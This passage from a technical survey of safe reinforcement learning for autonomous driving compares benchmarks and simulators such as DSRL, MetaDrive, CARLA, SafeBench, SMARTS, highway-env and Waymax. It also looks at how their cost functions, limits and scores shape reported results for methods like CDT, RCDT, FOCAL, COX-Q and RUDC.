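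The nine driving tasks combine three road difficulties (easy, medium and hard) with three traffic densities (sparse, mean and dense). Each task has 1,000 trajectories of at most 1,000 steps. The observation is a list of 261 numbers, with no camera images, and the action has two parts. The highest total cost in any trajectory is 85 on the easy and hard roads and 50 on the medium ones.

The DSRL code page lists a Creative Commons Attribution licence for the data and an Apache 2.0 licence for the code. A download contains the observations, actions, rewards and flags marking the end of each episode, with the costs in a separate array.

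### Speeding counts as a cost

In DSRL's driving tasks, three kinds of event add cost: collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Liu and colleagues list all three in the appendix of both versions of their paper, but later descriptions often omit speeding. For example, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives only collisions and driving off the road as examples of events that add cost.

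The confusion probably arises because MetaDrive's standard cost function has no term for speed. DSRL's installation instructions use a separate copy of MetaDrive instead of the standard release, and that copy can have a different cost function. The paper does not give the speed at which cost begins or the cost assigned to each event, so a user who needs those values has to look in that copy's code.

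The recorded totals are consistent with a cost that includes speeding. A car can easily speed for 85 steps, or 8.5 seconds at MetaDrive's usual ten steps per second, but 85 steps of collision would require a very long scrape or many separate impacts.

Combining the events in one number makes the results harder to interpret. If a step of speeding adds as much to the cost as a step of collision, a policy can halve its cost by slowing down on empty roads and still hit as many cars as before.

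### The score and a worked example

DSRL reports two numbers for each policy. With R for a policy's average return, C for its average total cost per episode and κ for the cost limit, they are

$$\hat R=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \hat C=\frac{C}{\kappa}.$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task. A normalised return of 0 therefore matches the worst recorded drive and 1 the best, and a policy can fall outside this range. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. (For a limit of zero, the formula adds a small constant to C and κ to avoid dividing by zero.)

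The standard limits for MetaDrive are 10, 20 and 40, and the published score is the average over all three. Take a policy with a cost of 15 per episode that drives the same way whatever the limit is. Its normalised costs are

- 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5
- 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75
- 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375

The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. If all its cost comes from collisions at 1 per step, the car spends 1.5 seconds of every episode in contact with something. A policy of this kind counts as safe at any cost up to about 17.1 per episode.

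The score can also fail to reveal a rare bad episode, as can any limit on expected cost. A car that incurs no cost in 19 test episodes and a cost of 85 in the twentieth has an average cost of 4.25, which is within even a limit of 5.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues compared seven methods. Each MetaDrive score covers 180 test episodes, with 20 for each combination of three training runs and three limits. The table gives averages over the nine driving tasks.

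| Method | Main idea | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Copy every trajectory | 0.42 | 2.06 | 9 of 9 |
| BC-Safe | Copy only trajectories within the limit | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1 of 9 |
| CDT | Predict actions from a requested return and cost | 0.42 | 0.80 | 2 of 9 |
| BCQ-Lag | Estimate values for actions like the recorded ones, with a Lagrangian weight | 0.54 | 2.05 | 8 of 9 |
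| BEAR-Lag | A variant of the same idea | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0 of 9 |
| CPQ | Penalise unsafe and unfamiliar actions | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 of 9 |
| COptiDICE | Reweight the data towards high reward within the limit | 0.58 | 2.77 | 9 of 9 |

BEAR-Lag and CPQ were the only methods that met the cost limit on every task, but they hardly drove. CPQ's return was lower than that of the worst recorded drive. Its cost was still above zero, whereas a parked car would have a cost of zero. If CPQ behaved the same at every limit, its score corresponds to a cost of about 1 per episode. That would fit a car that runs off the road soon after the start, if leaving the road adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, as in standard MetaDrive.

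CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, had the best balance on average, but on medium roads with dense traffic its cost was 2.41 times the limit. BC-Safe also looks safe on average, but on hard roads with sparse traffic its cost was 3.25 times the limit, even though it copied only drives that had met the limit. One possible reason is that some of those drives were reckless but happened to meet little traffic. A policy that copies them will crash when there are cars in the way.

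Liu and colleagues tuned the methods by running trial policies in the simulator, because they wanted to measure each method at its best. They acknowledge that tuning without such runs is an open problem. A company with only recordings from real cars could not tune its policies this way without testing unfinished ones on the road. The scores are therefore probably higher than the same methods would reach using recordings alone.

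### Asking for a return and a cost

CDT and its successors train a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict the recorded action from the last few hundred steps of a drive and the total reward and cost that the car went on to accumulate. In use, the operator replaces those totals with targets, such as a high reward and a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from the targets. One trained policy can therefore serve several cost limits.

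The weakness is that the network learns to match a requested cost, when a safe policy should only have to stay below it. The request may also ask for something the data rarely contain. Bai and colleagues give a bound on the mismatch between request and result,

$$\text{mismatch}\le k\,\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2,$$

where k is a constant and H the number of steps in an episode. The recorded drivers reach the requested return and cost with a probability of at least α from any starting point, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from a fixed, predictable outcome.

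If one recorded drive in 100 matches the request, the bracket equals 102. If one in 1,000 does, it equals 1,002, and the bound is almost ten times looser. In an episode of 1,000 steps, H² is a million, so the bound is informative only if events are almost perfectly predictable, and random traffic is not. As printed, the inequality for cost also limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, while a safety guarantee would have to limit how far it can rise above it. The bound helps explain why rare requests fail, but it does not guarantee that any policy is safe.

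Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, changes CDT in three ways. It gives more weight to recorded drives with a high return and a cost below a reference level. It adds an estimate of future reward to the training objective, to discourage excessive caution, and subtracts an estimate of future cost, with a weight that rises and falls as in the Lagrangian method.

### Staying where a violation is avoidable

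*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that builds on the earlier FISOR. FISOR checks whether any policy could avoid every future violation from a given state. Such a policy exists for a car 50 metres behind a stationary lorry if the car can still stop, but not for a car 5 metres behind it at full speed.

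FOCAL learns from the recordings to distinguish states where a violation can be avoided from states where it can't. Training moves the policy towards higher reward in the former and less severe violations in the latter, while keeping it close to the recorded actions in both. When driving the car, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those it predicts to be unsafe and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If it predicts that every candidate is unsafe, it takes the one it predicts to be least unsafe. This is a safety filter based on learned predictions, and Keswani and colleagues state that it reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

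### Results from 2026

Both 2026 papers use all nine MetaDrive tasks, but Bai and colleagues average over the standard limits of 10, 20 and 40, while Keswani and colleagues use a single, stricter limit of 5. The table also includes two other offline methods. TraC learns to imitate desirable trajectories and avoid undesirable ones, and LSPC confines the policy to a learned range of safe actions.

| Method | Figures from | Cost limits | Training runs | Normalised return | Normalised cost | Tasks over the limit |
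|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDT | Bai and colleagues | 10, 20, 40 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| TraC | Bai and colleagues | 10, 20, 40 | Not stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | Bai and colleagues | 10, 20, 40 | Not stated | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2 of 9 |
| FISOR | Bai and colleagues | 10, 20, 40 | Not stated | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 of 9 |
| LSPC | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 6 of 9 |
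| FISOR | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 of 9 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 5 of 9 |

RCDT and FOCAL have almost the same normalised cost but do not drive equally safely. FOCAL's 0.70 corresponds to an average cost of 3.5 per episode. If RCDT's cost rises in proportion to the cost limit, its 0.71 corresponds to about 7 per episode at a limit of 10 and 28 at a limit of 40.

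FISOR shows the effect of the limits more directly because its return on each driving task is the same in both papers. Its cost is between 1.2 and 1.4 per episode by either paper's figures, but the score is 0.08 in one and 0.25 in the other.

RCDT clearly improves on the seven original methods under the original rules. It reached a return of 0.69 while meeting the averaged cost limit on every task, whereas none of the seven exceeded 0.42 with an average cost within the limit. Its gain over CDT was much larger in MetaDrive than in the two robot suites, where the average return rose by only 0.02 to 0.04. Bai and colleagues tested each component's contribution only on three robot speed-limit tasks, so it is unclear which changes helped with driving. In two tasks with sparse traffic, RCDT's normalised costs were close to the limit, at 0.96 and 0.98.

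FOCAL's driving results are less impressive. It met the stricter limit on all nine tasks, but so did FISOR, with about the same return and roughly a third of the safety cost. FOCAL's advantage is speed. In a walking-robot task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR, which refines each action over many passes. But FISOR's 18 milliseconds per step would still be fast enough for MetaDrive's ten decisions per second, although a car's computer might be slower.

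Small differences between papers deserve little weight. The original paper reports a normalised cost of 0.80 for CDT, but Bai and colleagues obtained 0.95 with the same code and recommended settings. Results differ more for the policy that copies every trajectory. This policy does not depend on the cost limit, so its score converts directly into a cost per episode, which is about 35 in the original paper and 16 in Keswani and colleagues' table.

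No method in the table reached zero cost on average, so none satisfies a limit that must hold at every step. FISOR and FOCAL are both trained to meet such a limit, but Keswani and colleagues note that the DSRL score tests only the average cost of an episode. The scores also don't show how often the car reached its destination or how much of its cost came from crashes rather than speeding. RCDT's higher return shows that it makes better use of the same recordings than CDT, but it could have crashed less often, or crashed more often and sped less.

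Learning from a real fleet's recordings could be harder than learning from DSRL's. DSRL's recorded drivers included aggressive ones, and the filter kept their unusual drives, so a network can learn what leads to a crash from many examples of costly behaviour. Ordinary traffic recordings would contain very few such examples, because human drivers rarely crash and nobody would crash cars on purpose to collect more. A network trained on them would therefore make its least reliable cost estimates in the situations just before an accident.

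## Driving simulators with scripted traffic: CARLA, SafeBench, SMARTS and highway-env

The driving policies described so far learned in MetaDrive or from its recordings, using a cost supplied by the environment. CARLA, SMARTS and highway-env are other open driving simulators. Their traffic is scripted, so other road users follow programmed rules and can react to the policy's car instead of repeating recorded journeys. All three simulators detect crashes, but researchers who want to apply a constrained method usually have to write the cost function themselves. The same is true of *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a smaller environment in which a learned model moves the other cars.

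| Simulator | What it models | What the policy can observe | Safety events it reports | Built-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 3D towns with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | Camera, lidar and radar data, or exact positions | Collisions and crossed lane markings; test tools add red lights and stop signs | None |
| SMARTS | Road networks with interactive traffic, for one or many learned drivers | Nearby vehicles, points along the route, lidar or top-down images | Collisions, leaving the road or route, driving the wrong way | None |
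| highway-env | Flat, simplified highways, junctions and roundabouts | Usually the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Collisions | None in its highway task, where a collision lowers the reward |
| TorchDriveEnv | Flat street maps with traffic lights | Three successive top-down images of 64 × 64 pixels | Collisions, leaving the road, traffic-light violations | None |

### CARLA's sensors and infraction scores

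CARLA, first released in 2017, has the most realistic images of the four. Users attach virtual cameras, lidar and radar to the car, so a policy can drive from raw sensor data and can fail because it doesn't recognise a pedestrian, which cannot happen in a simulator that gives the policy exact positions. Another sensor reports every collision, with the object hit and the strength of the impact, and a fifth reports when the car crosses a lane marking. CARLA supplies no reward or cost function, so users write both.

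The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition run in the simulator, includes safety in a driving score. Under its original rules, the score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

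Because the score mixes safety with progress, it can rank a dangerous car above a harmless one. A car that finishes after hitting three vehicles scores 21.6, while one that covers a fifth of the route without an infraction and then stops scores 20. The score is also known only at the end of the route, so a constrained method cannot use it as a cost at each step. The collision and lane sensors are better sources for that cost.

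### highway-env, SMARTS and TorchDriveEnv

highway-env, which Edouard Leurent published in 2018, leaves out cameras and 3D scenery. Cars are rectangles on flat roads, and the policy usually reads a short table of nearby vehicles' positions and speeds. Training is fast, and any failure comes from the driving decision, since there is nothing to misperceive.

Its standard highway task has the reward

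$$R = a\,\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}} - b\cdot\text{collision},$$

with a small bonus for keeping to the right-hand lane. Here v is the car's speed, the speed range is 20 to 30 metres per second, a is 0.4 by default, b is 1, and "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. The environment then rescales the result to between 0 and 1, which removes the incentive to crash early that negative rewards can create.

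A side effect of rescaling is that a fast car could crash halfway through about half of its episodes and still match a slow car's average return. In the right-hand lane, a car earns 1 per step at 30 metres per second and 0.73 at 20, which adds up to 40 and about 29 over the default 40 steps. A researcher could raise b, but would have to find a suitable value by trial and error, as with any fixed penalty.

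SMARTS, from 2020, focuses on interaction between vehicles. Its background cars can come from SUMO, an open traffic simulator, and they brake, give way and change lanes in response to one another and to the policy's car. Several learned drivers can also share a road. The simulator flags collisions and departures from the road or route at each step, so a cost function takes only a few lines of code. Choosing the numbers is harder, as the COX-Q experiment below shows.

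TorchDriveEnv ends an episode when the car hits another road user, leaves the road or violates a traffic light. The car receives a reward of 1 for moving at least half a metre in a step and 10 for reaching the next point on the route, with a small deduction for jerky steering. The only penalty for a crash is the loss of rewards the car would have earned later. Lavington and colleagues tested four standard algorithms, and even the best still crashed and left the road at rates they call non-trivial. Policies trained on empty roads also performed poorly when other cars were added.

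The simulator's code has an Apache licence, but the traffic comes from a commercial online service run by the company Inverted AI, which offers academics free or cheap access. One request places the other cars, and another moves them at every step. This saves users the expense of running large traffic models themselves, but it makes the environment depend on a closed service. If the company changed the model behind the service, later researchers could not reproduce a published result exactly.

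### How SafeBench generates dangerous scenes

A car can complete many simulated journeys in ordinary traffic without meeting a serious hazard. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a public test platform built on CARLA, therefore creates hazards deliberately. It starts from eight situations that the US road safety agency lists as common before crashes, including an obstacle on a straight road, a vehicle running a red light and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Each situation has ten routes with different road layouts and surroundings.

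Four generators then search for versions of each scene that cause a crash. A generator proposes settings for the other road users, runs the scene and uses the result to choose the next settings. Some generators need a driving policy to attack during the search, so Xu and colleagues first trained a stand-in with SAC on ordinary scenes.

| Generator | What it searches for | Scenes that caused a collision | Scenes kept after selection |
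|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Starting positions of other road users, learned by trial and error | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim | Changes to other vehicles' paths | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | Settings of rule-based scenes, tried on a grid | 67.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | Changes to paths that respect set constraints | 73.4% | 82.1% |

The first two generators search only for crashes and can produce behaviour that breaks traffic rules or physical laws. The other two have rules or constraints to prevent this. The difference affects how to interpret a crash, because even a perfect driver might hit a car that swerves in a way no real car could. The constrained generators still caused more collisions on average than the unconstrained ones, so plausible scenes can be at least as demanding.

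The generators produced 3,140 scenes. Xu and colleagues ran four test policies through all of them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies crashed. The share of a generator's scenes that they kept therefore indicates how well those scenes work against policies other than the one they were designed to defeat. The rule-based CARLA generator had the highest share.

### SafeBench's driving algorithms and results

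The four test policies were trained with the standard algorithms PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG (TD3's predecessor). None of these is a constrained method. Training used ordinary scenes, with a reward for following the route and penalties for collisions, speeding and energy use.

SafeBench offers four kinds of input. The basic version has four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead. The others add directions, a top-down map or a front camera image. The results below are for the basic version, so a policy could react to a car in front but wasn't given the position of a cyclist approaching from the side. Some of its crashes may be due more to this missing information than to the training algorithm.

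The platform reports ten metrics. Four measure safety: collisions, red lights run, stop signs run and distance driven off the road. Three measure progress along the route, and three cover driving manners, such as harsh acceleration. Their weighted sum gives an overall score between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Overall score, ordinary scenes | Overall score, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |
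| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |

In the dangerous scenes, PPO crashed in 60.3% of runs, TD3 in 78.3% and SAC in 82.9%. PPO also strayed least from the road, but it ran red lights more often than SAC or TD3. SAC had an overall score of about 0.5 despite its high collision rate. The overall score is a weighted sum, so smooth steering and good route-following can offset collisions, which makes the collision rate a more useful measure of safety.

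Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between performance in ordinary and dangerous scenes, since PPO came first in the dangerous scenes and third in the ordinary ones. The evidence for this is thin, because PPO's ordinary score was only 0.014 below the best and DDPG scored low in both settings. However, the table does show that a good score in ordinary scenes was a poor predictor of how a policy would handle a hazard. SAC and TD3 scored well in the ordinary scenes but crashed in most of the dangerous ones.

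The collision rates do not predict crashes on real roads, because every scene was chosen for causing crashes. The final test scored the same four kinds of policy that were used to select the scenes, which raises their collision rates. A new algorithm might crash less often partly because the scenes were not selected for making it crash. A fair comparison would need a new set of scenes or the full 3,140.

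SafeBench can also test the software that interprets sensor data, separately from any driving policy. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues changed the types, colours and orientations of objects in front of the car. The average precision of a lidar-based vehicle detector fell from 86.8% to 59.8% at moderate difficulty. The precision of a detector that combined lidar with camera images was lower on normal scenes, at 76.5%, but fell only to 62.0%. A driving policy that relies on such a detector could meet its safety constraint with perfect information but fail when the detector misses a car.

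### Testing a policy is different from training it under a constraint

SafeBench evaluates trained policies in dangerous scenes. Its collision rate is a safety metric computed over complete runs, so a constrained method cannot train on it directly.

A researcher could train in SafeBench's scenes by counting each collision toward a safety limit, but would then need to hold back other scenes for testing. One crash per 100 runs would be a poor record on ordinary journeys but could be excellent in scenes designed to cause crashes, where some might be unavoidable, so the limit would need to be interpreted differently. Training only on hazards could also produce a car that brakes whenever it sees another vehicle.

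### Turning SMARTS into a constrained task

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) defined a cost function for SMARTS to test a new method, COX-Q, in three scenarios. In the first, the car overtakes a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway. The other two are an intersection and a T-junction, both without traffic lights, where the car turns left across traffic and then changes lane.

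They also made the car's motion more realistic. They report that a car with SMARTS's default controls can stop from top speed in a tenth of a second. They capped acceleration and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and let the policy change its commands only every quarter of a second, so the policy has to anticipate conflicts.

The reward is the distance travelled in metres, plus 30 for reaching the goal. The cost is 10 for a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or leaving the planned route. All of these except leaving the planned route also end the episode. A car that has not arrived within 60 seconds is stopped and counted as a timeout.

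The cost limit is 0.01 per episode, which allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes at a cost of 10 per event. The researchers expected the policies to stay above this limit during training. They chose it so that reward and cost would often conflict, the situation COX-Q is meant to handle.

Li, Kooij and Spaan had tried more elaborate designs and found problems with each:

- When episodes continued after an unsafe event, as MetaDrive's safe-driving task does after a crash, cars that had left the road often stayed there until time ran out. The stored experience filled up with useless steps and learning suffered.
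- When collisions cost more than other violations, the car learned to drive off the road to escape a collision. If a collision costs 10 and leaving the road costs 1, the second choice looks ten times better, even if braking earlier would have avoided both.
- When they used warning measures such as time to collision (the seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction), the car learned faster at first but ended up driving worse. They suspect that such measures favour particular ways of avoiding danger.

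These observations come from trials on three scenarios and may not hold elsewhere. Giving a scrape and a fatal collision the same cost also has a drawback, because it does not train the policy to choose the scrape when one of the two is unavoidable.

### How COX-Q explores

COX-Q builds on SAC, which explores by trying random variations on its preferred action. Another form of exploration goes further, shifting each action towards whatever the networks estimate could earn more reward. In traffic, this may make the car accelerate into a gap that is too small.

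COX-Q corrects the direction of the shift when the predicted cost is above the limit. Let g_r be the direction of change in the action that raises estimated reward fastest, and g_c the direction that raises estimated cost fastest. The method starts with g = g_r − λg_c, where λ is the Lagrangian weight. If a shift along g would still increase the cost, it removes the part responsible:

$$g^* = g-\frac{g\cdot g_c}{g_c\cdot g_c}\,g_c.$$

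Suppose an action consists of acceleration and steering towards a free lane, with reward gradient g_r = (3, 1), cost gradient g_c = (2, −1) and λ = 0.5. Accelerating then raises both reward and cost, while steering raises reward and lowers cost. The starting direction is g = g_r − λg_c = (2, 1.5), which raises the cost at a rate of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5. Removing the component of g along g_c gives the corrected direction (1, 2), which has less acceleration and more steering. This direction keeps the cost constant and raises the reward at a rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

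The full method makes a similar correction if the shift would reduce reward, and it accounts for how much the policy already varies each part of the action. It also shortens a shift that would push the predicted cost over the limit. The component that tunes the maximum length of the shift during training was switched off for SMARTS, because the policies were nearly always over the limit and it would have reduced the shifts to zero.

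All of this depends on cost estimates from neural networks. Early on, these networks have been trained on few crashes, and Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that the method does not control the cost effectively at that stage.

### Results on SMARTS

The baselines were four other constrained methods: PPOPID, the variant of Lagrangian PPO mentioned earlier; SAC with the Lagrangian method; CAL, which uses deliberately pessimistic cost estimates; and ORAC, which explores towards high reward and low cost but does not limit the cost of exploring. Each method trained for 512,000 steps per scenario, followed by 2,000 test episodes. The table shows combined collisions, departures from the road and rule violations in testing, except in the last column, which covers training in all three scenarios.

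| Method | Overtaking: unsafe / timeouts | Intersection: unsafe / timeouts | T-junction: unsafe / timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID | 430 / 0 | 214 / 0 | 289 / 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 196 / 2 | 53 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 193 / 1 | 24 / 1 | 36 / 17 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 100 / 887 | 19 / 12 | 33 / 86 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 103 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 21 / 5 | 4,582 |

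COX-Q had the fewest unsafe events at both junctions and about as many as ORAC when overtaking. The clearest difference between the two was in timeouts, as ORAC's car ran out of time in 44% of the overtaking episodes, while COX-Q's always either finished or had an unsafe event. In training, COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events as ORAC, although CAL had fewer still.

No method met the limit, which allows an average of two unsafe events in 2,000 episodes. COX-Q had 14 in its best scenario. Its average cost per episode was about 0.07 at the intersection and 0.5 when overtaking, or 7 and 50 times the limit. The overtaking result is partly due to the simulator, where background cars change lane instantly and without signalling. The policy's car may have no time to react, so the limit may be impossible to meet.

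Each driving policy was trained with only one random seed because training took so long. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results when only the seed changes, as the large spread between CPO's runs in MetaDrive showed. The 2,000 test episodes measure one trained policy accurately, but they don't show whether a second training run would have produced a similar one. Even without that problem, COX-Q's lead over ORAC at the intersection, 14 events against 19, is small enough to be due to chance. PPOPID's poor results are also weak evidence against it, because its settings were general recommendations for runs of a million steps.

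Li, Kooij and Spaan's robot experiments, which used ten seeds, provide firmer evidence. In speed-limit tasks, COX-Q's corrected exploration kept the safety cost during training near or below the cost limit, while ORAC's style of exploration did not. In navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, the two performed about equally because reward and cost seldom conflicted.

Even the better methods would be too unsafe to train on a real road. Training across the three scenarios totaled about 106 hours of simulated driving, during which COX-Q had an unsafe event every 83 seconds on average.

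### A cost for closeness at a highway-env intersection

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, made different choices for a four-lane intersection without traffic lights in highway-env. They wrote a cost that increases as the car approaches danger, but used it only to train the constrained methods they compared with their own. It is

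$$C = w_d\,c_{\text{dist}} + w_c\,(\text{collision}) + w_c\,(\text{road violation}),$$

with w_d = 1 and w_c = 5. The distance term depends on how close the car is to another vehicle or the road's edge. For each, a scaled value rises from 0 at 3 metres to 1 at 1 metre, so a gap of 2 metres gives 0.5. The paper does not spell out how the two values combine.

Most of the methods apply the limit of 0.2 to predicted future cost. If the distance term equals the scaled value, a single step at 2.6 metres from another car uses up the limit. Normal driving through a busy intersection could exceed it without real danger. This may be one reason some of the constrained policies stopped and waited until time ran out.

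Their own method, RUDC, extends the same group's 2025 conference paper, which combined a cautious policy with a safety filter. RUDC trains five networks to predict the whole range of possible returns and chooses actions by the average of their worst 25% of predicted returns. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among the networks and the spread of their predictions. A control barrier function then corrects the action, using the car's equations of motion and assuming that other vehicles keep their current velocity.

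The filter is stricter when uncertainty is high. It loosens the safety condition whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile, so it is looser than an ordinary barrier function most of the time. A barrier function with slack no longer guarantees that the car stays in the safe region, although Li, Yu and colleagues describe this approach as preserving safety guarantees.

They trained each method three times and tested it on random routes through the intersection. In the table, a violation is an episode that ends in a collision or a broken traffic rule, and a frozen episode is one that times out for lack of progress.

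| Method | Success | Frozen | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% |
| Safety Layer | 77.3% | 0.2% | 22.5% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% |
| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Fixed barrier function | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| RUDC without its filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
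| RUDC | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The fixed barrier function had almost the same violation rate as RUDC, but mostly because its car hardly moved. Adjusting the filter to the policy's uncertainty let the car cross the intersection without raising the violation rate. In a harder test with left turns and 50% denser traffic, the violation rate rose to 7.9% for RUDC and 16.5% for Unrolling Safety Layer.

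RUDC's filter uses information about how the car moves, which the other methods lacked. The fairest way to measure the filter's effect is therefore to compare RUDC with and without it. The filter reduced violations from 10.1% to 4.5%. Decisions took 22 milliseconds on average and less than 60 at worst on a powerful graphics card, fast enough for the task's ten decisions per second.

Zhang and colleagues also compared five of these methods in MetaDrive. Feasible Actor-Critic was the safest of the five in MetaDrive but third here, although the violation rates of the best three here are too close to rank with confidence after three runs. Safety Layer did worse than unconstrained SAC at the intersection, but in MetaDrive it reduced the share of steps with a cost.

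### Why the costs are hard to compare

The table sets the two user-written costs beside the built-in cost from MetaDrive's original safe-driving experiment.

| Experiment | Cost | Limit | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, original experiment | 1 per step with a crash or off the road | 1 per episode | About one brief crash per episode |
| SMARTS, COX-Q | 10 per unsafe event, most of which end the episode | 0.01 per episode | One unsafe event in 1,000 episodes |
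| highway-env, RUDC's baselines | 5 for a collision or road violation, plus an amount for closeness | 0.2 in predicted future cost | One collision in 25 episodes, if closeness and discounting are ignored |

A cost of 0.5 per episode would be well within MetaDrive's limit but 50 times the SMARTS limit. In highway-env, a car could incur that cost by passing 2 metres from another without touching it. Dividing each cost by its limit, as DSRL does, puts the costs on one scale but does not make the limits equally strict.

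Event rates are easier to understand, but they also depend on the task. SAC with the Lagrangian method had an unsafe event in 2.7% of test episodes at the SMARTS intersection, while the Lagrangian baseline at the highway-env intersection had a violation rate of 12.4%. The two studies differ in their traffic, routes, vehicle controls, network designs, cost functions and definitions of a violation, so these figures don't show that COX-Q, at 0.7%, is safer than RUDC, at 4.5%.

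Running both methods on the same task would settle the matter, and public code makes that easier. Li, Kooij and Spaan have published their code on GitHub, so other researchers can reuse or replace the SMARTS cost. Li, Yu and colleagues give the formula and most of the settings but no link to their code. Anyone repeating their comparison has to rebuild the intersection and choose how to combine the distance terms, and that choice affects how strict the limit is.

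## Driving simulators built on recorded traffic, and formal traffic rules

Some open simulators replace scripted traffic with scenes recorded on real roads, either by sensors on a test car or by a drone overhead. The road layouts and starting positions are realistic, but the recorded cars cannot respond to the policy's car, which can distort a collision cost.

Most of the costs described so far cover only crashes and leaving the road. Researchers have also written parts of traffic law as formulas that a simulator can check at every step.

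### How a recording becomes an environment

A traffic recording contains a map and the position, heading, speed and size of every road user, recorded several times a second. To turn a recording into a task, the software gives the policy control of one vehicle and uses that vehicle's last recorded position as the goal.

CommonRoad-RL, an open toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, turns recorded traffic into driving tasks. In the paper *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff converted 16.5 hours of drone recordings of German motorways into 3,000 scenes of 40 seconds. In each scene, they picked a vehicle at random, saved its first and last states, and deleted it from the recording. The policy's car starts in the first state and has to reach the last.

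Waymax, Waymo's own simulator (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), loads nine-second clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains over 100,000 clips of city traffic at ten frames per second. The first second sets up the scene, and the remaining 80 frames become the time steps of the episode.

GPUDrive, from New York University and Stanford, uses the same clips but can have the policy control many road users at once, each with its own goal. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) found that about 2% of these goals are unreachable because of labelling errors, such as a car-park exit marked as an impassable road edge. GPUDrive leaves the affected vehicles on their recorded paths. Otherwise, a cost for leaving the road would penalise them for driving where the real vehicles drove.

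### Replayed and reactive road users

The simplest way to move the other road users is to replay their recorded paths. MetaDrive's Waymo experiment used this method, so a car that braked unexpectedly could be hit from behind. Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 12 metres apart. The policy controls the front car and brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian, where the original driver kept going. The replayed car behind continues at 15 m/s and hits the front car after 2.8 seconds at a relative speed of 8.5 m/s. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked at 5 m/s² would have stayed at least 8.25 metres behind.

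Waymax flags a collision at every step in which two vehicles' outlines overlap. When the policy's car brakes for a pedestrian, a replayed car close behind can drive straight through it. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, they overlap for about nine steps, so a cost of 1 per step would add up to 9 even though the policy braked correctly. A Lagrangian method would respond by giving cost more weight, and the policy could learn not to brake for pedestrians when another car is close behind.

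Reactive road users avoid this error. In Waymax, they can follow their recorded paths at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that also controls MetaDrive's traffic. Fu and colleagues trained policies with each kind of traffic and tested them with both. The reward was −1 for a collision and −1 for being off the road. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

| Traffic in training | Tested with replayed traffic | Tested with reactive traffic |
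|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| Reactive | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The policies trained with replayed traffic collided far less often when the other cars could brake. Some of the difference probably comes from rear-end collisions like the one above. But reactive traffic can also make driving too easy. The policies trained with reactive traffic collided almost four times as often when the other cars no longer gave way, and Fu and colleagues suspect that these policies had learned to rely on others to brake.

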